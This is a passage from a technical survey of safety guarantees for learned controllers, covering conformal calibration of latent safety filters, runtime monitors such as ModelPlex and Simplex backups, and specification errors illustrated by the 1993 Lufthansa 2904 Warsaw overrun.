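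Their score is the largest distance between a pedestrian's predicted and actual position at any time in the journey, so the probability applies to the whole trajectory. When the plan changes, they widen the safety radius by the maximum distance the change could move the pedestrian. Their guarantee has separate probabilities for the calibration data and the new journey. It relies on a general inequality that is looser than the Beta calculation, so 95 per cent confidence in a 95 per cent guarantee requires about 600 recorded journeys. It also requires a known limit on how strongly a pedestrian reacts to the car, and I don't see how anyone would establish one for real streets.

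The environment may also change independently of the filter. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Calibration on the original trajectories gives no bound for hazards inside the zone, however many trajectories there are. They use adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts during operation and bounds only a long-run average of errors.

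### What a poor encoder costs

In their study of conservatism, Mootz and colleagues prove that a filter conformally calibrated on any encoder's latent accepts a hazard with probability at most δ. A hazard is an action after which the backup controller can no longer keep the system safe. If the filter switches to a reliable backup whenever it refuses an action, the chance of leaving the recoverable states is also at most δ, but only for one step.

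An encoder that mixes safe and hazardous situations therefore pays in refused safe actions. To measure this cost, Mootz and colleagues use logged actions labelled by their outcome. Because latents are continuous, no two logged actions have exactly the same latent, so they group similar latents and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. Unlike the fiber defect, it can be counted without knowing the true state. Take 100 safe actions and 20 hazards in four cells:

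| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 15 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 15 |

Cells B, C and D contain hazards and 50 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 50 per cent. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of these hazards has to refuse everything in those three cells, including their 50 safe actions. It can accept everything in A, so it doesn't have to refuse any other safe actions. The same reasoning proves that, in general, the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse if it accepts no hazard in the data.

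The minimum applies only to a filter that misses no hazards. A filter that is allowed to miss 5 per cent of hazards can accept cell B, and it then refuses 20 per cent of safe actions instead of 50. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. If every action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, so the overlap is useful only for comparing encoders at the same resolution.

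### Three places to put the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues compared three filter designs on the maze with a randomly placed block. The first trains a classifier on the latent of an ordinary world model. The second adds the safety labels to the world model's training. The third trains a separate encoder on the safety labels alone and leaves the world model unchanged. The data were 3,000 episodes of random pushes on the ball, and the backup was to brake. With 598 calibration hazards, each from a different episode, and δ = 2 per cent, the threshold was the 11th smallest score.

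| Latent | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| World model trained with labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters accepted about 2 per cent of hazards, as the theorem predicts, and the one using the separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the others. But the filter on the ordinary world model accepted 15 per cent of block hazards, those that exist only because of the block. It still met its overall target because the bound averages over all kinds of hazard, and most involve the walls, which it handles well. A guarantee for one particular kind of hazard requires separate calibration on that kind.

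The overlap picked out the best encoder but was less reliable for ranking the other two. Training with labels lowered the overlap slightly, yet the resulting filter refused slightly more safe actions. That difference is small compared with the variation between calibration draws. Refusals also depend on how well the classifier learns. A classifier given the full true state, including the block's position, refused 25.9 per cent of safe actions, more than the classifier given the separate encoder's latent.

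Mootz and colleagues then let a planner steer the ball to a goal. The rate of reaching the goal is calculated over the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut off the goal, and the contact rate is calculated over all 150 episodes.

| Filter | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Ordinary world model | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| World model trained with labels | 32% | 0% | 1% |
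| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, but about 7 per cent of those episodes ended in a contact, though δ was 2 per cent. This does not contradict the theorem, because an episode can contain many hazardous proposals. After a refusal, the planner plans again and may propose another. Exchangeability is also doubtful, because the calibration hazards came from random pushes and the new ones from a planner heading for a goal. Mootz and colleagues leave the extension to planned actions for future work. The other two filters had fewer contacts partly because they left the ball stranded in more than 60 per cent of the episodes with a reachable goal.

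### Safety inside a model, and confidence in the model

Conformal calibration does not model how the system moves, so it provides little information about a whole trajectory. The TaxiNet study modelled whole runs, with a single estimated probability for each perception error. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues replace each probability with an interval. If the network reported a particular position in 20 of 200 images, for example, the model allows any probability in a confidence interval around 10 per cent.

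The result is an *interval Markov model*, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and may lie anywhere within an interval. The model also includes every grid cell the system could reach next under the known equations of motion. A model checker then searches for the least favourable combination of these probabilities and cells, and returns a lower bound, 1 − β, on the probability that a trajectory meets the specification.

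A sound abstraction allows everything the real system can do. Peper and colleagues call a model a *statistically sound abstraction* if, with probability at least 1 − α over the data used to build it, the real system's distribution of trajectories is one of those the model allows. Their first theorem combines the two probabilities:

Pr over data [ Pr over trajectories (specification met) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α.

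The inner probability is over journeys, and the outer one is over data sets. With α = β = 0.05, the theorem guarantees that for at least 95 per cent of data sets, the method's claim that 95 per cent of journeys are safe is true. It does not guarantee that the claim is true for any particular data set.

The published procedure does not seem to meet this definition. It divides α among the possible estimates within one grid cell, but not among the cells. The 95 per cent confidence level then holds for each cell separately, so with hundreds of cells, some intervals may well miss the true value.

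The second theorem concerns a new environment, where Peper and colleagues collect more data. They start from a uniform prior over the error probabilities in each cell and update it with the new counts. The share of the updated distribution that lies inside the old intervals is their confidence, 1 − γ, that the model covers the new environment. If it does, the bound 1 − β carries over. This confidence is a degree of belief based on one data set and a prior, whereas 1 − α describes how often a method succeeds over many data sets.

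Widening the intervals makes a new environment more likely to fall inside them, but it also means the model checker has to account for worse cases. An engineer can therefore raise one of the two figures by accepting a lower value for the other.

### The case studies

In the first case study, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint within 100 steps without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. The grid had 576 cells with 200 estimates in each. At α = 0.05, the guaranteed chance of success was 0.69 from the farthest start and 0.84 from the nearest.

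Peper and colleagues then tested 14 environments against a model that guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.58. In the four with the original noise, the agent always succeeded, and the confidence that the model covered them was between 0.65 and 0.78. In the ten with strongly biased estimates, the agent succeeded between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, and the confidence was zero. The confidence values separated the two groups perfectly, but the test left out milder shifts, which they could not clearly label as inside or outside the model and for which an engineer would most need the method.

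Even at face value, the numbers give a weak guarantee. For an agent that never failed, a confidence of 0.78 and a success chance of 0.58 multiply to 0.45. The reported confidences are also medians over the grid cells, so up to half the cells may have lower ones, although Peper and colleagues state the theorem for their most conservative method. They use the median because cells with little data would otherwise lower the figure.

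The other case study was the mountain car, a standard benchmark in which a weak car must climb out of a valley. A network estimated the car's position from noisy images. The guaranteed probability of reaching the top within 200 steps was 0.9991 from the two starting states reported. In both, the car is high on the final slope and already moving fast towards the goal. Under the benchmark's standard equations, it reaches the top from either state within four steps even in full reverse, so the figure is almost no evidence of how well the image-based estimates work.

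### Probability for the start, worst case for the images

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, use probability for only one part of the problem. They assume that the starting position is random and that engineers can sample it, but that nobody knows how likely each kind of light or road surface is. They therefore sample the starts and, for each one, verify the controller against every image that a generator can produce over a fixed number of steps. If V of N sampled starts pass, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a new start leads to a safe run is at least

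V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

The probability applies to each trajectory, and a separate confidence level applies to the sample of starting states. The proof, like others that use a surrogate, does not assume that errors are independent. The guarantee covers only the chosen number of steps.

Ma and colleagues sampled 2,000 starts for tasks that included aircraft taxiing and lane following. At 95 per cent confidence, the square-root term in the formula is 0.03, so the formula would give only 97 per cent even if every start passed. Much of that 3-point shortfall comes from the inequality, since an exact binomial calculation for the same result gives 99.85 per cent.

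The theorem assumes that every real image lies within a fixed distance of some generated one. For the experiments on a small physical car, Ma and colleagues adapted their generator with 400 hand-labelled photographs. The stated confidence does not include the chance that the theorem's assumption is false, and sampling more starting states would not reduce that chance.

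## What a runtime monitor adds

A *runtime monitor* checks that some premise of the proof still holds while the system runs. It can detect when road conditions differ from those on the day engineers collected the brake-test and calibration data. Monitors fall into four kinds, according to the premise they check.

| What triggers the alarm | What the monitor compares | Premise it checks |
|---|---|---|
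| Unfamiliar input | The current observation or latent with the training data | The learned parts are working on the kind of data they learned from |
| Unexpected motion | The predicted next state with the measured one | The model covers the real motion |
| A violated assumption | An estimate of a named quantity, such as friction, with its assumed limit | That assumption |
| Closeness to the unsafe region | The current state with the edge of the invariant set | The system can still be kept safe |

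One kind of monitor cannot replace another. A monitor that measures closeness relies on the model being correct. For a car on ice travelling at 20 m/s with 40 m left to stop, the dry-road formula still gives a margin of 6.7 m. Comparing predicted with measured motion would reveal the ice once the car braked hard enough. The runtime check on TaxiNet is closest to the first kind, since it checks for network activity that accompanied large errors on earlier images.

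### A check on two measured states

Comparing predicted and measured motion requires a rule for how much disagreement matters. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) use theorem proving to derive this rule from the verified model, so the model allows every step that passes.

One example is a water tank that must not overflow. At the start of each cycle, the controller measures the water level x and chooses a net inflow f between −1 and (m − x)/ε, where m is the maximum level and ε is the longest time until the controller runs again. The level then changes at rate f, so even the highest permitted inflow can at most fill the tank by the time the next cycle starts.

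The monitor uses two successive measurements. The first gives the level x, and the second gives the new level x⁺, the flow f⁺ that the controller chose in between, and the time t⁺ since that choice. The monitor has to establish that the model has a run from the first measurement to the second.

1. The model may repeat its cycle any number of times, so a single cycle that connects the two measurements is enough.
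2. In that cycle the controller chooses some flow. The second measurement shows that it was f⁺, so f⁺ must lie within the permitted range.
3. Solving the equation of motion gives a level of x + f⁺T after T seconds. The elapsed time was t⁺, so x⁺ must equal x + f⁺t⁺.
4. The level must never be negative during the cycle. It changes at a constant rate, so checking the two ends is enough. The elapsed time must also be at most ε.

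What remains is arithmetic that a computer can evaluate in every cycle:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0.

If the first state meets the proof's starting condition and every pair of consecutive measurements passes the monitor's check, the measurements form one run of the model. The safety proof covers all such runs, so every measured state is safe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies ModelPlex to a self-driving model, says that the later state in a passing pair "inherits the safety proof".

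A sound abstraction must allow every step that the real system could take. ModelPlex checks only that the model allows the steps the system does take, which is much easier because it doesn't require knowing the true system in advance. The theorem still treats the measured values as the state. It lets variables outside the model, such as the water temperature, change freely, so it offers no protection if one of them matters for safety. It also doesn't show that the level sensor is accurate.

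Readings from real sensors would constantly violate the equation for x⁺, so Mitsch and Platzer also build models with bounds on sensor error, flow disturbance and clock drift. The monitor checks whether any values within those bounds are consistent with the measurements. Wider bounds mean fewer false alarms, but the controller has to leave more room at the top of the tank.

### Why one check is not enough

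Suppose the tank holds 1 litre and contains 0.6 litres, and the controller runs every 2 seconds. The highest permitted inflow is 0.2 litres per second. If an unmodelled 0.05 litres per second also flows in, the tank overflows by 0.1 litres before the next measurement. The check on two states detects the deviation only after the overflow.

Mitsch and Platzer therefore use three monitors. The *model monitor* is the check just derived. The *controller monitor* tests each command before it reaches the valves and replaces any that the verified controller isn't allowed to give. The *prediction monitor* checks whether the command would keep the tank safe until the next cycle under any disturbance up to a stated size. With a disturbance limit of 0.05 litres per second, it lowers the highest inflow in the example from 0.2 to 0.15.

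The prediction monitor needs that limit. If reality can depart from the model by any amount between measurements, no monitor can guarantee safety.

Monitoring the safety condition itself would be simpler, but the alarm would come only after the tank had overflowed. An alarm triggered by leaving the invariant set would also come too late, because the proof no longer guarantees that the controller can keep the system safe from there.

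In a simulation by Mitsch and Platzer, the controller monitor rejected an unsafe inflow after 4 seconds, and the fallback drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, they added an unmodelled inflow of 0.05. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, early enough for the fallback to keep the tank safe. The controller monitor did not react, because it checks only commands.

Checking the physics takes much larger formulas than checking the controller alone. Mitsch and Platzer automatically generated controller monitors for the tank, a cruise control, a robot and a speed-limit system. These had between 12 and 163 operators, and the faster of two methods derived each in under 24 seconds. Model monitors, which check the physics, were produced with an older version of the tool and some manual help. They had 1,111 operators for the cruise control and 19,850 for the speed-limit system.

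### Handing over to a backup

An alarm is useful only if the system can then do something safe. In the *Simplex architecture*, an untrusted controller runs the system until a decision module hands control to a simpler, verified one. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex monitors can trigger the same kind of switch, but they check compliance with the whole model as well as the safety of the commands.

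A state is *recoverable* if the backup controller, starting there, keeps the system in recoverable states from then on. These states form an invariant set for the backup, and the decision module has to switch to the backup before the system leaves that set. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to do this by shrinking the set by the furthest the state could move in one time step and switching at the smaller boundary.

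The untrusted controller may also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out during a turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed no model of the pilot, because its safety argument depended only on the recovery manoeuvre.

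Engineers can compute the recoverable set in advance or simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state in every cycle. The simulated manoeuvre must stay within the limits and end in a state known to be safe, such as at rest for a car. Simulation works for systems too complicated for the set to be computed in advance, but Hobbs and colleagues note that forecasts get less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer. A simulation that checks only sampled moments also doesn't prove safety between them. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still identifies describing the recoverable region as the main constraint on safe switching.

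The backup need not have a proof. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace advance verification of the backup with checks at run time and prove that the overall design is safe. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s despite sometimes giving unsafe commands.

All these designs need the decision module and the backup to keep working. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if both run in every control cycle, so the guarantee fails if an operating-system crash stops either one.

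### When an alarm comes too late

When an assumption fails during a run, a monitor can extend the guarantee to that run only if the violation changes something the monitor measures, the alarm comes in time, and the fallback is safe from the state the system has reached by then. The first condition isn't always met, because some failures produce exactly the same latents and inputs as safe operation.

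For the braking car, the second condition can fail by a few metres. Suppose the monitor raises the alarm when the car is 40 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, but the brakes take effect 0.5 seconds later. The car coasts 10 m in that time, which is more than its margin of 6.7 m. It starts braking 30 m from the obstacle, too late to avoid hitting it.

This margin covers a delay of at most 6.7/20, or about a third of a second. To allow for a half-second delay, the monitor must raise the alarm while the car still has 33.3 + 10 = 43.3 m left. If the untrusted controller might be accelerating at 2 m/s² during the delay, the car needs 47 m, the same distance the earlier rule requires for accelerating.

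Detecting a violation uses up part of the delay that the proof allows. A single odd measurement may be noise, so designers often have the monitor wait for several before it raises an alarm, and the car keeps moving in the meantime. If a ModelPlex check runs every half-second, the whole allowed delay could pass before a check fails. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) therefore proves recovery from a model violation only for the case where the fallback acts as soon as the violation starts.

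The third condition is easy to miss when the alarm signals a model error, because the fallback's proof may depend on the same model. If the alarm sounds because the car is slowing less than predicted, the car can no longer brake at 6 m/s². On the wet road, it needs 50 m to stop and another 10 m for the delay, so the alarm would have to come at 60 m. For the fallback to work after this alarm, the designer has to compute its recoverable set for the wet road from the start.

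### Combining uncertain monitors

Many assumptions cannot be checked with certainty from sensor readings. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) give each assumption a monitor that estimates the probability that it holds, then combine these probabilities according to the logic of the proof.

One method first verifies the system under explicit assumptions, joined by "and" or "or". A monitor then estimates the probability that each assumption holds. The method calibrates each monitor on recorded runs, so that an assumption given a probability of 0.8 holds about 80 per cent of the time. If the proof needs two assumptions at once, the method multiplies their probabilities. For example, a car that is 90 per cent likely to be on a dry road and 90 per cent likely to have an accurate distance estimate gets a confidence of 0.81.

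Multiplying the probabilities assumes independence. Ruchkin and colleagues consider this conservative unless violations share a cause, but the effect of a shared cause depends on the formula. If rain both wets the road and spoils the distance estimate, the two assumptions tend to fail together. The chance that both hold can then be as high as 0.9, and the product underestimates it. Assuming independence is dangerous when the proof needs only one of two sensors to work. It gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, but if rain disables both sensors at once, the true figure can be as low as 0.9.

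The proof helps limit overconfidence about safety. The system is safe whenever the proof's assumptions hold, so the probability of safety is at least the probability that they hold. If a monitor overestimates the probability that the assumptions hold by at most some amount, using that estimate as the probability of safety overestimates safety by no more than the same amount.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated mountain car and an underwater vehicle, with two assumptions each. For the car, the average gap between stated confidence and actual safety was 0.285 and 0.241 for the single monitors and 0.129 for their product. For the underwater vehicle, the product's gap was 0.107, barely smaller than the better single monitor's 0.111.

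The worst overstatement matters more than the average gap when the confidence determines whether the system switches to a backup. In the worst band of confidence values, the product overstated safety by about 0.18 in both systems. Squaring the product removed the overstatement for the underwater vehicle but raised its average gap to 0.239. For the mountain car, squaring barely reduced the overstatement.

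### Treating unfamiliar situations as failures

World models make monitoring harder because they can predict a familiar outcome in an unfamiliar situation. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car drives into a region missing from the training data, and the world model predicts that the car jumps to a safe place elsewhere. A monitor checking the predicted latent would not flag it, because it looks like ordinary driving.

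Seo and colleagues therefore check the transition. They train several networks to predict a probability distribution over the next latent from the current latent and action. They then pool these distributions, measure the spread of the result, and subtract the average spread of the individual distributions. The difference is zero when every network predicts the same distribution, however wide, and large when the networks disagree, which suggests that they were trained on too little data about that transition.

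The filter adds transitions with high disagreement to the failure set and learns a backup policy that avoids them. It can therefore steer the robot away from unfamiliar states before it reaches them, whereas a separate alarm would go off only once the robot was there.

In a test where the training data contained no failures, the resulting filter recognised 95 per cent of unsafe states. The figure was 56 per cent for a version that checked only how common the latent was. Raising the full filter's disagreement threshold by 0.3 reduced its figure from 95 to 43 per cent.

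Conformal calibration sets the threshold using only familiar trajectories, because examples of the unknown are by definition unavailable. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms on familiar data but does not bound missed hazards. The world model may also predict a familiar transition badly.

In a larger simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The results cover 1,000 starting positions. "Total uncertainty" is a cruder measure that does not separate disagreement from ordinary randomness.

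| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Adding disagreement cut failures by a third compared with the filter for known failures, but one attempt in five still failed.

### When a wrong model agrees with itself

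Disagreement between networks depends only on the latent and the proposed action, not on how far the robot then moves. Cao and Bansal show the consequence with their slippery zone, where the car moves faster than in training. The networks had all been trained on the same normal driving, so they made the same wrong prediction. Their disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, and it stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed.

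A second existing method, ACoFi, compares the safety value of the current state and action with an estimate computed one step later, and becomes more cautious if the first value was too high. But both numbers come from value functions trained inside the wrong world model, so a residual of zero, meaning no overestimate was detected, shows only that the learned values are consistent with each other. In the slippery zone, the later estimate was higher, as if the car were getting safer, so the residual stayed at zero for several steps and the car crashed.

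Cao and Bansal instead compare the predicted latent with the one the encoder computes from the next image. They use the error to set a radius around each new prediction:

1. Before the run, use recorded trajectories to set a maximum radius. Start with that radius.
2. After each step, record the prediction error and check whether it exceeded the current radius.
3. If it did, lower a running error allowance by 0.04. If it did not, raise the allowance by 0.01.
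4. Set the next radius so that the share of recorded errors above it is roughly the allowance, but never exceed the maximum.
5. Search the latents within that radius of the next prediction for the lowest safety value, and switch to the backup if that value is too low.

This method is called *adaptive conformal inference*. The two adjustments balance when one in five prediction errors exceeds the radius, which was the target rate in the experiments. When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction error jumped, the radius grew and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

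Cao and Bansal tested their filter and three others on a real robot arm whose task was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings under three conditions with each filter, 480 runs in all. When the arm jerked the tomato out suddenly, their filter and the one based on disagreement prevented many failures, while the other two mostly did not. When the world model received images that were ten steps old (about two-thirds of a second), their filter rescued twice as many failed throws as the next best.

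The comparison was less one-sided in a simulated task where the arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. With altered timing or delayed images, the filter based on disagreement had the fewest failures, but it often classified the arm's situation as unfamiliar and left the arm stalled. The arm completed the most tasks with Cao and Bansal's filter.

Their coverage theorem guarantees much less than these results might suggest. With the simulated arm's settings, it guarantees with 95 per cent probability that the error exceeds the radius on at most a fraction 0.3 + 17/T of the steps in a T-step run, which is 47 per cent for 100 steps. Under the theorem, those steps could also be consecutive and occur when the robot is near an obstacle.

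Even when the true latent lies within the radius, the filter may evaluate it wrongly. The search accounts for error in the estimated state, but it uses a value function learned from the faulty world model. If that function is based on the car's normal speed, it can overvalue a position in the slippery zone even when the position is exactly right. Cao and Bansal accordingly describe their method as reactive and without a formal safety guarantee.

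## The specified region and the intended concept

A runtime monitor can confirm that the model is accurate, that the sensors work and that the car is inside its invariant set, but all of these checks take the safe region as given. If a designer specified the wrong set of states as safe, the car may still be about to hurt someone, even if the proofs are correct and every check passes.

Suppose the specification requires the car to stop before any stationary object in its lane. The car is travelling at 10 m/s past a row of parked vans, and its lane is empty. A child steps out from behind a van 6 m ahead. The car needs 100/12 = 8.3 m to stop, so even with immediate full braking it hits the child at √(100 − 2 × 6 × 6) = √28, or 5.3 m/s. The proof still holds, because it covers only stationary objects in the lane and the child was moving.

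The designer could have defined d as the distance to the nearest object of any kind. Then d jumps to 6 m when the child appears, although in the model it can change only at the rate −v, and the accident counts as a modelling error. So whether the accident is an error in the model or in the specification depends on what d means. A monitor that compares predicted and measured motion would register the jump, though too late to help, but under the narrower specification no measurement conflicts with the designer's assumptions.

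### Assumption, specification, requirement

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out where such errors sit in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997), a paper on how to state what software is for. Its message, in the words of Zave, is that for requirements the environment "is the only thing". Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, sets out the scheme with three kinds of statement:

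- The requirement R is a condition that people want to hold in the environment.
- The environment assertion E is a condition that holds there whatever the machine does.
- The specification S is a condition on what the machine and the environment share, such as sensor readings and motor commands.

The specification is adequate if

E, S ⊢ R,

which means that R follows from E and S with no further knowledge of the environment.

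Jackson's example is a lift that must rise to a floor and stop there. A sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor switches off. A machine that switches the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on stops the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the car actually coasts 12 inches, it stops 3.75 inches too high. The program still satisfies S, but E is false and R fails.

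A safe region corresponds to S, because it constrains variables that the machine can measure or compute, and the intended concept corresponds to R. In the example of the street with parked vans, E included the false assumption that anything the car might hit is already in its lane.

Some parts of E deserve more trust than others. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde separates physical laws, which always hold, from *domain hypotheses*, such as that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°, and from *expectations* about what people will do. He considers a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the motor speeds up, as it does when a driver sets off. The motor also speeds up when the air conditioning starts, so a driver who turns on the cooling in a parked car releases the brake.

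E also has to connect formal terms to things in the world, and that connection is informal. Zave and Jackson call it a *designation*, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, following their paper, defines as an informal description of what an atomic formal term means. Jackson points out that people may well disagree about whether one car hit another, whereas a computer leaves no doubt about whether somebody hit a key. Even for "collision", which seems the clearest concept in the braking example, somebody has to decide whether it covers a wing mirror brushing a cyclist's sleeve.

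### Lufthansa 2904

On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and struck an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The aircraft's computer had blocked the braking devices for nine seconds after the first wheels touched down, because the aircraft did not yet meet the computer's definition of being on the ground.

The definition appears in the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). Once the crew had selected them, the ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift, would extend if either of two conditions held:

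- the shock absorbers of both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each; or
- the wheels of both main landing gears were turning faster than 72 knots.

The thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards, could deploy only if the first condition was met. The wheel brakes instead required the wheels on both sides to reach 80 per cent of a computed reference speed.

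The crew expected a crosswind and banked to the right to counter it, so the right wheels touched first. The flight recorder gives the sequence:

| Seconds after first contact | Distance along runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right main gear touches |
| 3 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | Nose gear touches |
| 4 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Crew select full reverse thrust |
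| 9 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left main gear registers contact |
| 11 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully extended |
| 14 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Full reverse thrust |
| 31 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | Aircraft leaves the runway |

The pilot tried the wheel brakes immediately after the first contact, but they did not work either. They started working about four seconds after the left gear registered.

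The rule had to prevent spoilers and reversers from deploying in flight and make them available after landing. The first requirement depends on the assumption that an aircraft is on the ground if its struts are compressed or its wheels are spinning, and nothing in Warsaw contradicted that. The second depends on the converse, that an aircraft on the ground soon compresses both struts or spins up both sets of wheels, which was false.

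The engineer Clive Leyman later estimated, in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996), that the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes when the nose wheel came down at an airspeed of 149 knots. That left 9.3 tonnes on the landing gear, and the two struts need 12.6 tonnes between them. The worn, lightly loaded tyres on the right also rode up on the standing water, so those wheels never reached the required speed. The wheel-speed condition was an alternative to the load condition, but the excess speed helped prevent both from being met.

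The failure lay more in how the rule fitted the concept of landing than in whether the sensors could separate landing from flight. The right strut was compressed from the first second, so a rule that accepted one main gear would have recognised the landing with the same sensors. According to Leyman, the larger A330 and A340 accept one main gear together with the nose gear. But if the pilots had landed with the wings level, each strut would have carried half of the 9.3 tonnes, too little to compress it. In that case, strut switches alone could not have distinguished the aircraft from one in flight, and Leyman estimates that the delay would still have been about four seconds.

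Even the recorded time of touchdown depends on how touchdown is defined. The recorder registers contact when a strut compresses, so the left tyres may have been skimming the water for some of the nine seconds.

The definition was one cause among several. The official report blames the crew's decisions first, and lists the design of the braking systems and gaps in the operations manual as contributing factors. The aircraft crossed the 50-foot point at 159 knots instead of its normal approach speed of 130, because the crew had added speed as a precaution against sudden changes of wind. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, against a limit of 10. The crew's instruments displayed it, while the control tower was passing on older wind readings. The crew could still have abandoned the landing.

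Leyman used his model to calculate that the aircraft needed 3,160 m to stop, on a runway about 2,800 m long. Removing only the braking delay shortens the distance to 2,745 m. Reducing only the airspeed, to 20 knots above normal, shortens it to 2,700 m. Without aquaplaning, the wheels would have spun up without the delay, and the aircraft would have stopped in about 2,350 m. Each change on its own would have prevented the overrun, and Leyman declines to name a single cause. His figures rest partly on aerodynamic values he guessed from experience, though the model reproduces the actual run to 70 knots within a few metres.

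### A boundary learned from labels

Investigators could compare the A320's definition with what happened on the runway because its designers had written it down, but a learned region has no written definition. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, learn such a region for a robot that must lift an open bag without spilling its contents. A network uses images that people have marked as failures or not to learn a *margin function* on the latents, which is positive for safe images and negative for failures. The failure set is every latent with a negative margin.

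People give yes-or-no labels because it is much easier to see that a bag has spilled than to say how close it came to spilling. But the margin function returns a number for every latent, including those between and beyond the labelled ones.

Suppose people label pictures of a car stopped near a pedestrian. They mark every picture at 1 m or less as a failure and every picture at 3 m or more as safe, and the data contain no distances in between. Any boundary between 1 m and 3 m fits these labels. If training favours a function that changes as gradually as possible, the boundary falls near 2 m. A barrier proof can then establish that the car never comes closer than 2 m, but that distance came from the training objective, and nobody judged it to be the right one.

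Nakamura and colleagues show how much depends on these gaps. An ordinary classifier jumps from one extreme to the other at the boundary, so a filter that uses it cannot distinguish a slightly risky action from a harmless one until the last moment. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a steep margin function can make the filter's value function steep. Where the dynamics do not drive neighbouring states apart, the value function is never steeper than the margin function. They therefore penalised steep gradients in training, and also trained the value function on the robot's ordinary task actions. On a real robot arm, the rate of safe, completed tasks rose from 38 to 80 per cent with no additional labels. The smoothing has a good engineering purpose, but it also influences where an unlabelled state falls, and the people who supplied the labels had no say in that.

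The method assumes that an image always shows whether the state is a failure. This assumption belongs to E in Zave and Jackson's scheme. If it is false, the labels mark states that *look* like failures, and the region excludes those states.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user change the region after training. The user supplies one picture of a situation to avoid, such as clutter swept into a certain part of a table. The system encodes the picture and treats every latent similar enough to it as a failure. A world model's raw latents are poorly suited to this comparison, so *AnySafe* trains an extra network, a projector, to emphasise features that matter for failure. It then measures similarity as the cosine similarity of the two projected vectors.

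Conformal calibration sets the threshold from pairs of situations that people have marked as similar, so the guarantee limits only how often the threshold leaves out a pair that people would call similar. Like the bound on missed hazards in the maze, this limit is an average, so the threshold may miss many more similar situations for one user's picture than for the rest, and that user has no way to know. Agrawal and colleagues also note that they calibrate the similarity score, but the filter applies the threshold to a learned value function that predicts how similar the situation will become. They assume that this function's errors are small.

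A single picture also leaves open which of its features the user meant. A car that avoids everything similar to a photograph of a child beside a parked van at dusk might avoid children, vans, or driving at dusk. Which of these it avoids depends on the pairs the projector was trained on. For a combination of features absent from those pairs, the boundary again depends on how the network extrapolates.

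### What the labels refer to

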